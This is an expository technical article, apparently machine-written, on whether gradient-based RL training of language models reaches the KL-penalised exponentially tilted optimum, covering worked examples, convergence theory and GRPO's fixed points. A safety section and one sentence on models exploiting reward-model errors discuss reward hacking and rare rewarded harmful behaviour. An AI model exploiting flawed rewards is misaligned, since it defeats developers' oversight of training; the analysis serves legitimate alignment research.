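# Does gradient-based reinforcement learning reach the exponentially tilted optimum?

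## The tilted distribution and how training tries to reach it

In the reinforcement learning stage of training, a language model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. This stage starts from a base model, which has already learned to predict text, and developers often add a penalty for drifting away from it. With this penalty, the best possible distribution over answers has an exact formula, which multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward and rescales the results to sum to one. This is called the exponentially tilted distribution, or the tilt. A training run adjusts the model using a finite number of its own answers rather than evaluating the formula, and its result can differ widely from the tilt.

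Suppose a base model shows some behaviour once in a billion answers. The reward is 1 for that behaviour and 0 for everything else, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.04. The tilt multiplies the behaviour's probability by exp(1/0.04) = exp(25), about 72 billion, which turns one billionth into a weight of about 72. All other answers together keep a weight of almost exactly 1, so after rescaling, the behaviour has probability 72/73, or about 98.6%, in the ideal solution. If we sample ten million independent answers from the base model, the chance that at least one shows the behaviour is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^10,000,000, or about 1%. An algorithm that learns only from these samples will most likely have no example of the behaviour to learn from, even though the ideal solution shows it in nearly every answer.

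Ten million samples is nearly twice the number used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports 10,400 training steps with 512 rollouts (complete sampled answers) in each, about 5.3 million in all. At a rate of one in a billion, nearly 190 runs of that size would produce one instance on average.

### The optimum and the cost of missing it

Fix a prompt. Let π0 be the base model, y an answer, r(y) its reward and π any candidate model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

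KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π0(y))

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and swapping the two arguments gives a different number. The objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π0)

where E_π is the average over the answers that π gives. To find the maximum, write down the tilt and call its rescaling constant Z:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, with Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)

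Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(y) = β·log π*(y) − β·log π0(y) + β·log Z. Substitute this for r(y) in the objective. The terms in log π0 cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. So the tilted distribution π* is the unique optimum, its value is β·log Z, and any other model falls short of that value by exactly β·KL(π‖π*). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives these results from one line of algebra and the non-negativity of KL. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the equivalence for an agent's whole trajectories.

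In the one-in-a-billion case, Z is about 73, so the best attainable J is 0.04 × log 73, or 0.17. The tilted model reaches this with an expected reward of 0.986 minus a penalty of 0.815. The base model's J is practically zero, so it falls only 0.17 short on a reward scale from 0 to 1, even though it almost never produces the rewarded behavior, which the tilted model produces 98.6% of the time.

The order of the arguments in KL(π‖π*) explains this. The divergence averages over the answers that π gives, so it stays limited when a model leaves out something the tilt favours. For the base model in the example, it is 4.3 (in natural-logarithm units). In the opposite order, KL(π*‖π0) is 20.4, and it would be infinite for a model that had stopped giving the rewarded answer altogether. A model can therefore fall only slightly short of the best objective value and still behave completely differently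 from π*.

The derivation also assumes that π can be any distribution, but a neural network with a fixed number of parameters may be unable to represent π*. In that case, the best it can reach is the representable distribution with the smallest KL(π‖π*), and no amount of sampling would close the remaining gap.

### What the tilt can change

If the base model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, the tilted distribution does too, because the formula multiplies π0(y) by a finite number. Moving any probability onto such an answer would also make the penalty infinite. In *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) likewise conclude that OAPL, a training method whose target is a tilt of a frozen reference model, can keep or reweight the reference model's clusters of behaviour but cannot add new ones.

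The tilt preserves the relative odds of equally rewarded answers because it multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, exp(r/β). If the base model gives one correct proof nine times as often as another with the same reward, so does the tilted distribution. When the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, the tilt shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones without changing the proportions among the right ones. This raises the log-odds of a right answer by 1/β. As β approaches zero, the tilted distribution approaches the base model conditioned on being right.

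The tilted distribution also limits how much any answer's probability can rise, to a factor of exp((r_max − r_min)/β), where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards. Tilting multiplies each answer's base probability by exp(r/β)/Z. The numerator is at most exp(r_max/β), and Z is at least exp(r_min/β) because it is an average of exp(r/β) over the base model's answers. With rewards from 0 to 1 and β = 0.04, the limit is the 72 billion of the opening example. A behaviour with base probability 10⁻¹³ could therefore reach at most about 0.7%, even with a perfect optimiser.

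Because β is inside an exponent, modest changes in it have large effects. The one-in-a-billion behaviour reaches 98.6% at β = 0.04, about 33% at β = 0.05, and only about 0.002% at β = 0.1. DeepSeek-AI set the coefficient to 0.001, at which the ceiling for a reward range of 1 is exp(1000), a number with 435 digits. It also replaced the reference model with the newest version every 400 steps, which divided the run into 26 stretches. Tilting an already tilted distribution adds the exponents, so if each stretch reached its own optimum, the result would equal a single tilt of the original base model with β 26 times smaller. At settings like these the ceiling hardly constrains training, so the practical limits must come from something else.

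Without a penalty, the optimum is not unique. Any distribution over the highest-reward answers is as good as any other, and which one training approaches depends on the path it takes. Many developers do train without the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) still treats the tilt as a reasonable model of such runs, on the grounds that training starts at the base model and rarely continues to convergence, so the result tends to stay close to the base model. Staying close does not establish that the result has the tilt's particular shape.

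### The Bayesian reading, and why it matters for safety

The formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) introduced this reading of penalised language-model training in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. According to Dymetman, researchers in control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning had derived the same exponential form years earlier, and language-model researchers largely rediscovered it.

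In their derivation, Korbak and colleagues set β to 1 and use rewards that are never positive, so exp(r(y)) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as a probability. If r(y) is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive, the tilt is exactly the base model conditioned on inoffensiveness. Maximising J is then variational inference, which searches a family of models for the one nearest to a posterior that can't be written down directly. They also point out that this interpretation separates two failures. A developer can reward the wrong thing, and so choose the wrong target, or can fail to approximate the target. A distance between the trained model and the tilt is a failure of approximation, and it can arise even when the reward is flawless.

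Whether training reaches the tilted optimum matters for AI safety because one reassuring argument assumes that it does. If reinforcement learning only reweights dispositions from pretraining, then a person who knows the base model and the reward can bound what training will bring out. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a study of how to use text-predicting models safely, relies on the Bayesian result, with the proviso that the equivalence emerges as training converges. In comments on the forum version of *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference*, one reader considers it very important that the trained model be some conditional of the original one, while another regards staying near the original distribution as more of a hack. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) call it a simplifying assumption that training reaches the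 tilt. They also show that reaching it can be dangerous, because an automated judge that overrates a few rare bad outputs will look accurate on samples from the base model, and the tilt then concentrates on those outputs. If the one-in-a-billion behaviour were harmful and rewarded by mistake, a run that stopped short would be safer than the formula predicts, but one that overshot or settled elsewhere could break the bounds that the safety argument relies on.

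### From the formula to a training run

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over when calculating Z, so nobody can compute π* directly from the formula. Rejection sampling can still sample from π* exactly. It draws an answer y from the base model, keeps it with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), and otherwise draws again. In the opening example, however, it keeps only about one draw in 986 million. Rare successes therefore require many draws for exact sampling as well as for gradient methods.

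Policy-gradient training changes the model's parameters instead. It rests on an identity for the gradient of the expected reward:

∇E_π[r(y)] = E_π[(r(y) − b)·∇log π(y)]

Here ∇log π(y) is the direction in parameter space that makes answer y more likely, and b is a baseline, usually an average reward. The algorithm draws a batch of rollouts, computes the bracketed expression for each and averages the results. Answers with above-average reward become more likely and the others less likely. Replacing r(y) with r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π0(y)) adds the penalty, which lowers the score of any answer that has become more likely than it was under the base model.

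The expectation in this identity is taken over the model's own answers, and a method that samples its answers from the current model is called on-policy. The exact gradient weights each answer by its current probability, so an answer with probability 10⁻⁹ gets a weight of 10⁻⁹, and it is usually absent from a finite batch. At the start of the opening example, π equals π0, so the penalty term is zero. If a batch also lacks the rewarded behaviour, all its rewards are zero, so the estimated gradient is exactly zero and the model does not change. Training on a larger set of prompts can overcome this, because all prompts share the same parameters and success on easy ones may raise the chance of success on hard ones. The formula for the tilt treats each prompt separately, so it does not capture this effect.

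Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan formalise the difference between exact and sampled gradients in a small model with two clusters of behaviour, one old and one new. They model on-policy training as minimising KL(π‖target), where the target keeps a set share of the old cluster. With exact gradients, training converges to the target and retains the old behaviour. With finite batches, some updates contain no sample from the old cluster, and training can then behave as if only the new cluster existed. To prevent this, they mix stored old samples into the batches with bounded correction weights, which leaves the average gradient unchanged.

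The experiments on reasoning models mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right. For mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to give its final answer in a fixed format so that a rule could compare it with the known solution; for programming, a compiler ran its code against test cases. A smaller set of rewards was for putting its reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit their errors during long training. Average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

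DeepSeek-AI used Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which draws several rollouts for the same prompt and scores each against the rest. The typical RLVR set-up, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) lays it out, gives each of the G rollouts a reward of 0 or 1 from the verifier. The score, or advantage, of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G))/std(r_1, …, r_G)

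DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used groups of 16 rollouts. If only one rollout in a group is correct, it receives an advantage of about +3.87, and each wrong one receives about −0.26. If eight are correct, the advantages are +1 for the correct rollouts and −1 for the wrong ones. If all 16 are wrong, every numerator is zero, and the prompt adds nothing to the reward part of the update. This happens often on hard prompts. When the model solves a question 1% of the time, about 85% of the groups for that question are all wrong.

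The group average replaces the separate value network that the older algorithm PPO trains to predict rewards. Because an advantage depends only on how a rollout compares with others in its group, practitioners often run GRPO with many more samples per prompt than other methods, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. GRPO also limits how far the model moves, using a clipping rule and a KL penalty. The clipping rule restricts how much an update can gain from changing an answer's probability relative to the slightly older copy of the model that produced the rollouts. The KL penalty enters the loss directly instead of being subtracted from the reward. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective itself, so GRPO does not generally converge to the tilted distribution, even with unlimited samples.

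Reinforcement learning can still preserve variety when rewarded answers are common. Nicolicioiu and colleagues built a test with 100 possible actions in four blocks, two of which earned the same reward. GRPO kept both rewarded blocks at every positive β they tried. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that can see a correct answer, collapsed onto whichever rewarded block the base model slightly favoured. Covering both blocks is a weaker result than keeping their exact odds, and with so few actions the sampler finds every rewarded block early. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also argue that optimisation tends to concentrate on-policy methods in general on fewer kinds of answer, even though the optimum of penalised reinforcement learning has no such preference.

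### Measuring what a model can do in many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It is the usual way to measure whether a model can solve a problem occasionally, which a single-attempt score does not show. If a model solves a problem with known probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p = 0.005, a single attempt almost always fails, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds about 39% of the time.

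In practice p is unknown. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n samples per problem, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized subsets of the samples that contain no correct answer, so the estimator amounts to averaging over every set of k attempts that the n samples could have formed. It is unbiased. Putting the observed rate c/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives an answer that is too low on average, because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p and random error in the estimate of p therefore inflates its average. The error can be large: for one correct answer in 200 samples and k = 100, the unbiased estimator gives 50% and the simple substitution 39%.

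Chen and colleagues found that their model Codex solved 28.8% of their 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how varied the outputs are. For one of their smaller models, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. A comparison between two models at large k can therefore reflect the sampling settings as well as the models. The choice of k matters just as much for judging reinforcement learning, because training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k at large k. This pattern is the basis for the claim that reinforcement learning narrows a model.

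Pass@k measures whether a model succeeds within a budget of k samples, not whether it could ever produce the answer. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) through a softmax function, which converts a score z_i for every token i in the vocabulary into a probability exp(z_i)/Σ exp(z_j). The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token has a positive probability at every step. A complete answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it is positive too. The model's exact support, the set of answers with probability above zero, therefore contains every sequence of tokens up to the length limit, both before and after training. The rule that zero stays zero never applies to such a model, but the ceiling on growth and the supply of samples still limit it.

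Decoding rules can give some answers a probability of exactly zero. Chen and colleagues used nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. An answer that needs a token outside that set can never appear, even though the underlying model gives it a positive probability.

An experiment can observe empirical support, meaning the problems on which a model produced at least one verified success at a stated sampling budget. Finding no success only limits how large p can plausibly be. After n failures in n independent attempts, the 95% upper limit on p is roughly 3/n, so a model that fails all 1,000 attempts at a problem may still have a success rate of up to 0.3% on it. Ten million failures in a row would be ordinary for the one-in-a-billion behaviour, so "never sampled" only means not sampled within a given budget.

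This affects how to interpret a claim that training gave a model a new ability. Suppose training raises the success rate on some problem from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. With 1,000 attempts each, the base model has about a 1% chance of at least one success and the trained model more than 99.9%. The problem will almost certainly be missing from the base model's empirical support and present in the trained model's, even though the exact support has not changed and the thousandfold increase is far below the 72-billion-fold ceiling at β = 0.04.

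## A problem with three answers, solved exactly and by gradient

In this problem, the base model gives only three answers to a prompt: a common correct answer with probability 10%, a rare correct answer with probability 0.1%, and a wrong answer with probability 89.9%. Both correct answers earn a reward of 1, and the wrong one earns 0. Each answer has its own logit, the score that the softmax function turns into a probability, so the model can represent any distribution over the three. Because the gradient is also computed exactly, any gap between the trained model and the tilted optimum must come from the gradient method itself rather than from too few samples or a limited network.

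At β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies the weight of each correct answer by exp(10), about 22,026. The three weights become 2,202.6, 22.03 and 0.899. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 98.97% for the common answer, 0.99% for the rare one and 0.04% for the wrong one. The common answer is still exactly 100 times as likely as the rare answer, and both are almost ten times as likely as before.

### How the common answer pulls ahead

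Now train the same model by gradient ascent without a penalty. Call the common, rare and wrong answers a, b and c, with logits θ_a, θ_b and θ_c. When β is zero, the objective J is the expected reward, π_a + π_b, which here is also the model's accuracy. The derivative of J with respect to an answer's logit is π_i(r_i − J), so in the limit of small steps the logits change as follows:

dθ_a/dt = π_a(1 − J)

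dθ_b/dt = π_b(1 − J)

dθ_c/dt = −π_c·J

Here t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The logarithm of the odds π_a/π_b equals θ_a − θ_b, and therefore

d/dt log(π_a/π_b) = (π_a − π_b)(1 − J)

The right-hand side is positive whenever the common answer is more likely than the rare one and the model still makes mistakes. Both correct answers have the same advantage, 1 − J, but the gradient multiplies it by each answer's current probability, so at the start the common answer's logit rises 100 times as fast as the rare one's. This increases the common answer's probability, which makes its logit rise even faster.

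Two quantities stay constant along this path, and they let us solve for the result without simulating the run. The three derivatives add up to zero, so the sum of the logits never changes. Now write w for exp(θ) and W for the sum of the three w's. Both 1/w_a and 1/w_b fall at the rate (1 − J)/W, so their difference never changes either. If each w starts at its answer's base probability, then throughout training

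w_a·w_b·w_c = 0.0000899 and 1/w_b = 1/w_a + 990

Setting the accuracy to 99% adds a third equation, w_a + w_b = 99·w_c. The solution is w_a ≈ 2.968, w_b ≈ 0.00101 and w_c ≈ 0.0300. The odds between the two correct answers rise from 100:1 to about 2,940:1, and the rare answer has a probability of about 0.034%. A tilt with the same accuracy gives the rare answer a probability of 0.98%, 29 times as much.

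The second constant also implies that 1/w_b can never fall below 990, so the rare answer's weight can rise only about 1% above its starting value of 0.001. If training continues, the common answer's weight grows without limit, and the rare answer's probability goes to zero.

| Accuracy | Rare answer, gradient | Odds, gradient | Time t, gradient | Rare answer, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1% (start) | 0.10% | 100 to 1 | 0 | 0.10% |
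| 50% | 0.17% | 296 to 1 | 7 | 0.50% |
| 90% | 0.10% | 887 to 1 | 13 | 0.89% |
| 99% | 0.034% | 2,940 to 1 | 61 | 0.98% |
| 99.9% | 0.011% | 9,340 to 1 | 513 | 0.99% |

The rare answer's probability rises at first, because both correct answers gain some of the probability that the wrong answer loses. It peaks at about 0.17% when the model is right half the time, returns to its starting level at about 90% accuracy, and keeps falling after that. In the late stage it is proportional to the square root of the error rate, so when the error rate falls by a factor of 100, the rare answer's probability falls by a factor of 10.

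### Natural policy gradient keeps the odds

The ordinary gradient finds the direction that raises J fastest for a given change in the logits. A natural policy gradient instead measures the size of a step by how far the distribution moves, using the local form of the KL divergence. To compute it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which for softmax logits is F = diag(π) − ππᵀ. The ordinary gradient is F times the vector of rewards, since each entry of that product is π_i(r_i − J). The inverse cancels F and leaves

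dθ_i/dt = r_i

up to a constant added to every logit, which has no effect on the probabilities. Both correct answers now rise at the same speed, however common they are. After time t the model is

π_t(y) = π0(y)·exp(t·r(y))/Z

which is the tilted distribution with β = 1/t. The run passes through the whole family of tilts, from weak to strong, and the stopping time sets the strength. In the example it reaches 99% accuracy at t = 6.8, equivalent to β ≈ 0.147, and the β = 0.1 tilt at t = 10. The odds stay at 100 to 1 throughout.

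Whether an unpenalised run stopped early resembles a tilt therefore depends on the kind of gradient. Nicolicioiu and colleagues treat such runs as approximate tilts because they stay near the base model. In the three-answer problem, the run is exactly a tilt under the natural gradient but not close to one under the ordinary gradient, which has already nearly tripled the odds by the time accuracy reaches 50%.

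*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that the natural gradient on softmax logits is the same algorithm as mirror descent with negative entropy, a standard optimisation method that multiplies probabilities by exponentials. It also proves that this method converges, with a guarantee that does not worsen as the number of actions grows.

When the gradient is estimated from samples, the equal speeds come with high variance. To estimate r_b without bias, the algorithm must divide each observed reward by the probability of the answer. In the example, the rare answer would on average contribute zero in 999 of every 1,000 draws and an estimated reward of 1,000 in the other. A language model also has no separate logit for each complete answer, so a natural gradient for its parameters only approximates the path above.

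### What exact gradients provably reach

For the ordinary gradient without a penalty, *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* proves that the expected reward converges to its maximum, but gives no rate. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that after t steps the shortfall in expected reward is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability of the best action during the run. It also proves that no unpenalised run of this kind can converge faster than in proportion to 1/t. The table above shows this pattern, with accuracy taking 61 units of time to reach 99% and more than eight times as long to reach 99.9%.

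When several actions are equally good, their argument uses the combined probability of all of them. The theorem therefore guarantees that accuracy in the three-answer problem approaches 100%, but it does not limit how unevenly the two correct answers share that probability.

The dependence on c can matter a great deal. Mei and colleagues ran exact gradient ascent on three actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Starting from probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, it came close to the optimum within 100 steps. When they swapped the first two probabilities, so that the best action started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the run moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to escape. Even with exact gradients, then, a policy can favour a worse answer for a long time if that answer starts out more probable than the best one.

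Problems with many successive decisions can be far worse. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that the softmax gradient can take exponential time or longer just to reduce the shortfall to a constant level. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* gives a simple example, though for a model whose parameters are the probabilities themselves. The example is a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the end. If the action that leads forward has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4). For H = 100 this is about 10⁻¹², although the model is far from optimal. A long written answer that earns a reward only if every step is right has a similar structure.

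Adding a penalty changes both the destination and the speed. Mei and colleagues analysed an entropy bonus of strength τ, which rewards the model for spreading its probability. With exact gradients and a small enough step, training converges to the distribution proportional to exp(r/τ). A KL penalty is the same problem with a different reward, because

r − β·log(π/π0) = (r + β·log π0) − β·log π

Setting τ = β and using r + β·log π0 as the reward makes the theorem's optimum exactly the tilt. In the three-answer problem at β = 0.1, these adjusted rewards lie between −0.01 and 0.77. Adding a small constant to each puts them between 0 and 1, as the theorem assumes, so exact penalised gradient ascent reaches the tilt.

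How quickly it gets there depends on the smallest probability in the distribution. Mei and colleagues showed that a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the optimal logits by at most

1 − τη·min π(y)

This holds as long as τη is at most 1. Near the β = 0.1 tilt, the smallest probability is 0.04%, for the wrong answer, so the bound takes about 1,700 steps to halve even at the largest permitted step size. To guarantee convergence over a whole run, they also derived a formula for a floor on the smallest probability. In the example that floor is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the theorem proves convergence but does not give a usable estimate of the training time.

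The slowness especially affects the odds between correct answers. Early in a penalised run, the reward dominates, and the odds in favour of the common answer grow much as they do without a penalty. The penalty later reverses this, but slowly, because the gradient multiplies the restoring force by the rare answer's small probability. Near the optimum, the excess in the log-odds shrinks at a rate of about 2β·π_b, or 0.2% per unit of time. In the example, accuracy reaches 99% at t ≈ 140, but the odds take several thousand units more to return to within a factor of two of 100 to 1. A developer who stops once accuracy levels off would therefore get a model with close to the tilt's accuracy but a quite different mix of correct answers. With the natural gradient, the same penalised run keeps the odds at 100 to 1 throughout, and its distance from the optimal logits shrinks at the rate β regardless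 of any answer's probability.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* also studies a penalty that takes the KL divergence in the opposite order, from the uniform distribution to the model. This penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, and it guarantees convergence in a number of steps that grows with the square of the number of actions. But its optimum gives equally rewarded answers equal probability, whatever the base model's preferences, so it differs from the tilted optimum. A language model also has far too many possible answers for the bound to be useful.

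### What sampling adds

These theorems assume exact gradients, but a real run estimates the gradient from rollouts. The rare answer has probability 0.001 under the base model, so the chance that it never appears in 800 draws (50 groups of 16) is 0.999^800, or about 45%.

Under ordinary gradient ascent without a penalty, never sampling the rare answer makes little difference, because the exact gradient barely raises its logit anyway. If the answer never appears and its logit stays fixed, its probability at 99% accuracy is 0.033%, compared with 0.034% under the exact gradient. Never sampling it matters much more for a method that targets the tilt, where the rare answer should become ten times as likely. More generally, the number of samples required grows as the base model's success rate falls. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove a bound on this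 number proportional to one over that rate for a simplified language model.

Chance matters more when two correct answers start out close together. Suppose each has a probability of 5%. The exact gradient would keep them equal, since π_a − π_b would be zero. But in about two-thirds of groups of 16 rollouts, one appears more often than the other and receives the larger update. This lead then grows according to the equation for the log-odds. With a small learning rate, the sampling noise averages out over many groups before a lead builds up, while with a large one, the first few draws can determine which correct answer takes over. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can therefore settle on different answers, whereas the tilt gives each answer half of the total probability on correct answers.

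### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the general form of the log-odds equation, for any number of outcomes and any rewards:

d/dt log(π_i/π_j) = π_i(r_i − J) − π_j(r_j − J)

They argue that maximising expected reward inevitably concentrates a model on few outcomes, regardless of exploration, entropy bonuses or the choice of optimiser. The equation does not support so broad a claim, because it describes only ordinary gradient ascent on softmax logits without a penalty. The natural gradient maximises the same expected reward and preserves the odds, and a KL penalty moves the end point to the tilted optimum. They also say that the leading outcome's odds grow exponentially. When correct answers are equally rewarded, the growth is much slower, because the factor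 1 − J shrinks as accuracy improves. In the three-answer problem, the odds eventually grow only as the square root of training time.

Their proposed correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability and treats the divisor as a constant when taking the gradient. The logits then follow

dθ_i/dt = r_i − π_i·Σ r_k

The first term comes from the natural gradient and treats common and rare answers alike. The second penalizes whichever outcome is already common, and the two terms balance when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. In the three-answer problem, this gives each correct answer 50%. The method prevents the common answer from taking over, but it does so by discarding the base model's 100 to 1 preference, so its result is no closer to the tilted optimum in that respect.

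Sinha and colleagues built this into GRPO by replacing an outcome's true probability with its frequency in the current group of rollouts. One of their experiments closely resembles the three-answer problem. Two end points on a grid earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both early in training, then went almost every time to the one with 35 paths. The scaled version kept visiting both at similar rates.

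They also trained Gemma-3 4B, a small language model from Google, on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several valid solutions. All the solutions are known, so they could measure what share of them the trained model produced. All the methods they compared used a KL penalty towards the pretrained model, including FlowRL, which is designed to match the distribution of rewards rather than maximise their average.

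| Share of valid solutions found | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 12.8% | 43.9% |
| 3D block structures | 31.6% | 26.9% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 10.7% | 60.7% |

These are large gains, averaged over five random seeds. But the comparison leaves out the untrained Gemma, so it can't distinguish variety that GRPO removed from variety the base model never had. In a separate test on designing drug-like molecules, the scaled method found 1,580 distinct molecules above a strict reward threshold within a fixed number of evaluations, against 418 for REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method for chemistry. On a harder version with a looser threshold, the scaled method found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1.

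Estimating frequencies from a group limits how much the correction can help very rare answers. In a group of 16, any outcome that appears has a measured frequency of at least 1/16, so the scaling can multiply its reward by at most 16, whereas the exact formula would multiply the rare answer's reward by 1,000. Before GRPO's normalisation, each correct answer's average credit then equals its chance of appearing in the group, which is 81% for the common answer and 1.6% for the rare one. The correction therefore reduces the ratio between them from 100 to about 51, but in theory it should reduce it to 1.

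Larger groups should bring the estimate closer to the true probability, but they also allow more extreme weights, so Sinha and colleagues set a minimum for the measured frequency. On the causal graphs, the share of solutions found was 17.6% with groups of 4 and 43.9% with groups of 16, then fell to 25.6% with groups of 32 at the same minimum. The method also requires a program that can recognise when two differently written responses are the same outcome. This is easy for a graph or a molecule but much harder for a mathematical proof.

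## What GRPO settles on, with and without its KL penalty

Unlike the plain policy gradient of the three-answer problem, GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and adds a sample-based estimate of the KL penalty directly to the loss. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) finds the algorithm's stationary policies, the distributions that a further GRPO update leaves unchanged. The analysis ignores clipping, which has no effect when steps are small enough, and assumes the model can adjust each answer's probability separately.

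### The rule at the fixed point

Let a(y) be the average advantage that answer y receives when the rest of its group comes from the current model π. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation of the rewards approach the model's own values, r̄ and σ, so

a(y) = (r(y) − r̄)/σ

In a group of two, the better answer gets +1 and the worse one −1, however large the gap between their rewards.

For the penalty, GRPO computes this quantity for each rollout:

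k(y) = π0(y)/π(y) − log(π0(y)/π(y)) − 1

The average of k(y) over the model's own answers is exactly KL(π‖π0), the penalty that leads to the tilt. But GRPO differentiates k(y) with the rollouts held fixed, which omits the effect of changing π on which answers are sampled. The resulting derivative with respect to π(y) is 1 − π0(y)/π(y), whereas the derivative of KL(π‖π0) is 1 + log(π(y)/π0(y)). The constant 1 has no effect because probabilities sum to one, so GRPO in effect uses the derivative of KL(π0‖π), the divergence in the opposite order. Vojnovic and Yun consider it unclear whether GRPO's designers intended this.

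At a stationary policy, moving probability from one answer to another brings no gain. This requires a(y) + β·π0(y)/π(y) to have the same value for every answer the model gives. Since advantages average to zero, that value must be β, and therefore

π(y) = π0(y)/(1 − a(y)/β)

The tilt would instead multiply π0(y) by an exponential. The two rules nearly agree when x = a(y)/β is small, because exp(x) and 1/(1 − x) are both close to 1 + x. But 1/(1 − x) grows without limit as x approaches 1, so a rewarded answer keeps gaining probability until its advantage falls below β.

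Now suppose that every answer is either right or wrong. Write p0 for the base model's success rate and p for the trained model's. In a large group, a right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), and the rule becomes β(p − p0) = √(p(1 − p)). Solving for p gives

p = [1 + 2β²p0 + √(1 + 4β²p0(1 − p0))] / [2(1 + β²)]

Vojnovic and Yun give β = 0.04 as the default in Hugging Face's TRL training library. With that β and a base success rate of 10%, GRPO settles on a success rate of 2.000608/2.0032, or 99.87%, so about one answer in 770 is still wrong. The tilt at the same β multiplies the base odds of 1 to 9 by 72 billion, which leaves one wrong answer in eight billion.

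| Base success rate | GRPO's fixed point | Tilt at β = 0.04 | β of the tilt that matches GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.96% | all but 1 in 72 billion | 0.128 |
| 10% | 99.87% | all but 1 in 8 billion | 0.113 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.84% | 98.6% | 0.037 |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 99.84% | 0.7% | 0.027 |

When there are only two reward values, GRPO's fixed point multiplies the base model's probabilities of all right answers by one factor and those of all wrong answers by another. The right answers therefore keep their relative probabilities, and on any single prompt the fixed point equals an exponential tilt with a different β. That β depends on how often the base model succeeded on the prompt, so no single β describes the trained model across prompts. With more than two reward values, the fixed point need not match any tilt, even on one prompt.

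The last row matters for safety arguments that rely on the tilt's 72-billion-fold ceiling, because GRPO's fixed point has no such ceiling. In the large-group limit, its success rate is at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99.84%, for any base rate above zero. A bound calculated from the tilt would therefore not hold for GRPO even with perfect optimisation, and a very rare rewarded behaviour would stay rare only if training sampled it too seldom to reinforce it.

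Smaller groups give a less extreme fixed point. With a base rate of 10%, it is 96.4% for groups of two and about 99.0% for groups of 16. But even for groups of two, it is at least 1 − β, or 96%, whatever the base rate.

### Restoring the tilt

Vojnovic and Yun describe two changes that together restore the exponential tilt. One multiplies each rollout's penalty by π(y)/π_old(y), where π_old is the copy of the model that produced the rollouts. This ratio equals 1 at the start of an update, but its derivative accounts for how the update changes the probability of each answer. The other subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The mean includes the rollout being compared with it, which multiplies the reward signal by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. With groups of 16, β = 0.04 therefore has the effect of β = 0.043.

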